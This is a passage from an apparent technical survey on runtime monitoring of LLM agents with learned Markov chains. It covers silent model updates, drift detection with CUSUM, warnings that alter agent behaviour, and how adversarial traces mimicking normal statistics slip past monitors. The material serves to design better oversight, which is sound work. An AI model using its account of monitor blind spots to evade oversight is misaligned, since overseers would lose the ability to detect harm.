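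This holds for the structure, but the combined automaton was built from traces of all four models. Automata built from a single model's traces allowed, on average, 96.2% of the steps in other models' airline traces, 97.2% in retail and 99.0% in telecom. A chain learned from the old model can therefore lack transitions that the new model makes.

Replay fitness also ignores the probabilities, and Cho and colleagues found that these did differ between the models. Suppose a new version of the database agent asks for confirmation in 20% of its visits to U, down from 70%. Each version's traces replay perfectly on the other's automaton, but the probability of harm from W rises from 3.0% to 7.0%.

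Failure prediction also got worse when Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on one model's traces and tested it on another's. The average AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.786, and for the worst pair it was 0.54, barely better than guessing. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the structure of their proposed safety architecture carries over after a change of language model, but developers have to estimate the probabilities again from new traces.

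### Updates that nobody announces

A developer may not know that the language model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Five of the nine companies document a way to request a fixed version, but none lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

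A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of ChatGPT-5 in long conversations, run through the same API about two months apart. In August, negative behaviours were roughly ten times as frequent as positive ones, and in October the ratio was reversed. Results for the older ChatGPT-4o stayed about the same, so a difference in test procedure is a less likely explanation.

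Even a dated model version may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with a GPT-4o version dated August 2024. A measure of how strongly the model's judgements influenced another agent averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight repetitions in June. According to the paper, an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation. However, a failure elsewhere in the setup could also have produced eight exact zeros.

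Smaller differences are harder to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The cause may be a silent change, as the paper suggests, or random sampling, which can produce different code even when the model stays the same.

The statistic in *RADE* (2026) runs into this problem too. It is the probability that two successive versions of a system produce different outcomes for the same request:

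D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

The probability that exactly one of two runs of the unchanged database agent does harm is 2 × 0.0303 × 0.9697, or 5.9%. If the new version did harm twice as often, D would be 8.7%. On a test set of 200 tasks, that is about 17 differences instead of 12, and the increase could easily be due to chance.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to see how much they differ by chance. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to create changes of known strength. One of the models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice alone, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily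 worse as the harmful share grew.

This result comes from chat questions rather than agent tasks, but it matters for anyone who shortens an agent's reasoning to save money. Reasoning length is part of the agent, so a Markov chain learned with long reasoning may not apply with short reasoning.

### When the monitor changes the agent

ProbGuard learns its chain from runs without warnings and does not update it while the agent runs. Once ProbGuard adds a warning to the prompt, the agent is in a situation that isn't in the log. Suppose a warning in U makes the database agent ask for confirmation 95% of the time instead of 70%. The risk from U falls from 12.1% to 2.2%, but the monitor still reports 12.1%.

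Warnings can also do damage. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model to predict failure from an agent's steps so far, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the program added a warning to the agent's context. These are the agents' success rates on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and ALFWorld, a simulated household:

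| Agent's language model | HotPotQA | HotPotQA with warnings | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 51.3% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 67.3% | 14.7% | 15.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% | 16.1% | 15.3% |

The same kind of warning lowered one agent's performance by three percentage points and another's by 29, so a developer can't assume that an effect measured with one language model applies to another. ProbGuard's warnings reduced harm in its household tests, but those tests used only one language model.

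Vasudev and colleagues suggest a trial on 50 tasks, with and without warnings. If p is the failure rate without warnings, r the share of failures that become successes, and d the share of successes that become failures, then the success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

In the ALFWorld trial, p was about 0.89, r 0.12 and d 0.56, which gives a gain of 4.5 percentage points. On their own, r and d are less informative, because an agent that acts randomly also switches between success and failure by chance. If it succeeds 60% of the time on every task, comparing two sets of runs without any warnings will give r = 0.6 and d = 0.4. The two terms then cancel, so the calculated gain is correctly zero.

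Relearning the chain from monitored runs creates another problem. The new chain gives the database agent a 97.8% chance of staying safe after reaching U, which is above a threshold of 0.9, so the monitor stops warning. The risk then returns to 12.1%. A monitor that stops every run in U collects no data on what would have happened next.

The developer can avoid this by adding a predicate for whether the agent has received a warning, and estimating the two cases separately. The predicate may double the number of states. The developer also has to keep collecting runs without warnings, preferably in a sandbox where the agent's actions can't do real harm.

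### Inputs chosen by an attacker

The frequencies in an ordinary log are averages over ordinary requests, but an attacker looks for the request with the worst result. Suppose one request in 10,000 always leads to harm. The risk in ordinary use is 0.01%, and a log of 3,000 runs has a 74% chance of containing no such request. An attacker who finds one can cause harm every time. If no request works reliably, the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63%.

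An attack can also look normal. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their automata can accept an adversarial trace if it preserves the usual statistics of which activity follows which. Tests with simulated attacks measure only the risk from those attacks. A bound over every permitted choice of actions, such as Baheri and Wei's certificate, is more suitable because it doesn't depend on how often the agent makes each choice.

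### Updating the probabilities

Continuing to count, as AgentGuard does, corrects the model slowly because old data outweighs new data. Suppose 1% of an agent's first 10,000 runs caused harm, and the risk then jumps to 3%. After 1,000 more runs, the overall average is only about 1.2%, and it takes 10,000 runs at the new rate to reach 2%.

Ranges of probabilities can be just as slow. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) describes a method that treats the current range as if it came from n earlier observations. After N new observations, k of them harmful, each end x of the range becomes

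(n × x + k)/(n + N)

and n grows to n + N. If the range is 0.9% to 1.1% after 10,000 runs, then 1,000 new runs with 30 harmful ones move it to 1.09% to 1.27%. It is still narrow, and nowhere near 3%. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that this kind of updating still works in a changing environment but will not converge to a fixed model.

The developer can instead let old data fade. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) divides the weight of an observation by a factor α for every unit of time that has passed. If the unit is one run, these are the results for an agent with 1% harm:

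| α | Runs until the weight halves | Equivalent number of equally weighted runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 70 | about 200 | 0.7 points |
| 1.001 | 693 | about 2,000 | 0.2 points |

An estimate that adapts quickly is almost too noisy to distinguish 1% from 3%. The noise is worse for rare states such as U, which the database agent visits only about 60 times in 200 runs.

Rechecking the model after every update can also be expensive, as Koohestani warns for complex agents. The robot-dressing system avoids this by deriving a formula for the result in advance. For the database agent, let q be the probability that a run leaving W goes to U, r the probability of returning from U to W, and b the probability of harm from U at the next step. Then

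h(W) = q × b/(1 − r × q)

With q = 0.25, r = 0.7 and b = 0.1, the formula gives 3.0%, and updating this result only requires substituting the new estimates. *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2012) proposes incremental verification methods and implements them in an extension of PRISM.

### How long a rise from 1% to 3% goes unnoticed

Change detection looks for the moment when new data stops fitting the old model. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies to a language model's reasoning steps. It starts at S = 0 and updates the sum after each observation:

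S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + Z_i)

Z_i is the logarithm of the ratio of the observation's probability after the suspected change to its probability before. If the suspected change is a rise in the rate of harmful runs from 1% to 3%, a harmful run adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10 to S, and a harmless run subtracts 0.02. The program raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold.

With a threshold of 4, an agent that still does harm in 1% of runs triggers a false alarm about once every 8,000 runs. If the risk rises to 3%, the alarm comes after about 260 runs on average, by which time the agent has done harm about eight times. Lowering the threshold to 3 reduces the delay to about 185 runs, but false alarms then occur about once every 2,700 runs. The general bounds in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) are much looser. For a threshold of 4, they guarantee only that false alarms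 are at least 55 runs apart on average and that the average delay is at most about 510 runs.

This calculation assumes that someone recognises every harmful run immediately. An agent with 1,000 runs a day would trigger the alarm within hours, while one with 20 runs a week would take three months.

Monitoring a chain's transitions can shorten the delay because some of them occur more often than harm. Suppose an update makes the database agent ask for confirmation in 50% of its visits to U instead of 70%, which raises its risk from 3.0% to 4.8%. If the developer accepts one false alarm in 3,000 runs, a CUSUM on harmful runs takes about 400 runs to detect the change, and a CUSUM on the agent's choices in U takes about 140. An alarm from the second CUSUM shows only that the agent's behavior has changed, and the change may be harmless. Monitoring many transitions also produces more false alarms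 unless the developer raises the thresholds.

CUSUM needs a guess at the probability after the change. *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a range for the initial estimate of the probability and a range for the number of earlier observations that estimate counts as. The range for the probability normally narrows as data arrives. If the observed frequency falls outside the initial range, the updated range can widen, which triggers a fuller analysis of when the change happened.

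Suppose the initial range is 0.5% to 1.5%, with the weight of 100 to 1,000 observations. If three of the next 300 runs are harmful, the range narrows from 1.0 to 0.8 percentage points, but if nine are harmful, it widens to 1.5 points. The check takes almost no computing time. When it detects a change, the program calculates new starting ranges from the data around the change. The method is designed for sudden changes in systems such as web services and sensors, so slow drift may be harder to catch.

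There is little evidence on how fast agents drift without an update, for example as they accumulate notes. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, but that figure comes from a simulation, so it can't be used to schedule checks on a real agent.

After an alarm, the developer has little data on the changed agent. Eight harmful runs in 260 give a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 6% for the rate of harmful runs, and the estimate is probably too high because a cluster of harmful runs sets off the alarm. For a known change, testing the new version before using it makes more sense. *Recursive Governance* (2026) requires developers to suspend an agent when its provider releases a new model version, discard the monitor's baseline and build a new one before the agent resumes work. This procedure takes the agent out of service and requires new runs, and it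 can't help with updates that the provider doesn't announce.

### Models of the environment alone

Baheri and Wei's shield is based on a decision process that contains only the results of actions. Such a process does not have to change when the language model changes, but it gives only bounds on the risk.

The environment can change too. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) describes benchmarks that add, rename and remove tools or change their parameters, then measure how much agents' success declines. It also cites an experiment in which agents noticed plausible wrong values from a faulty tool far less often than explicit error messages. If a tool starts returning such values, the agent and a monitor that records only "success" or "error" may both miss the fault.

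For a decision process, the developer therefore has to apply change detection to each tool's results and start a new log for any tool whose version changes. Changes are again hardest to detect in rarely used tools, because their results arrive too slowly.
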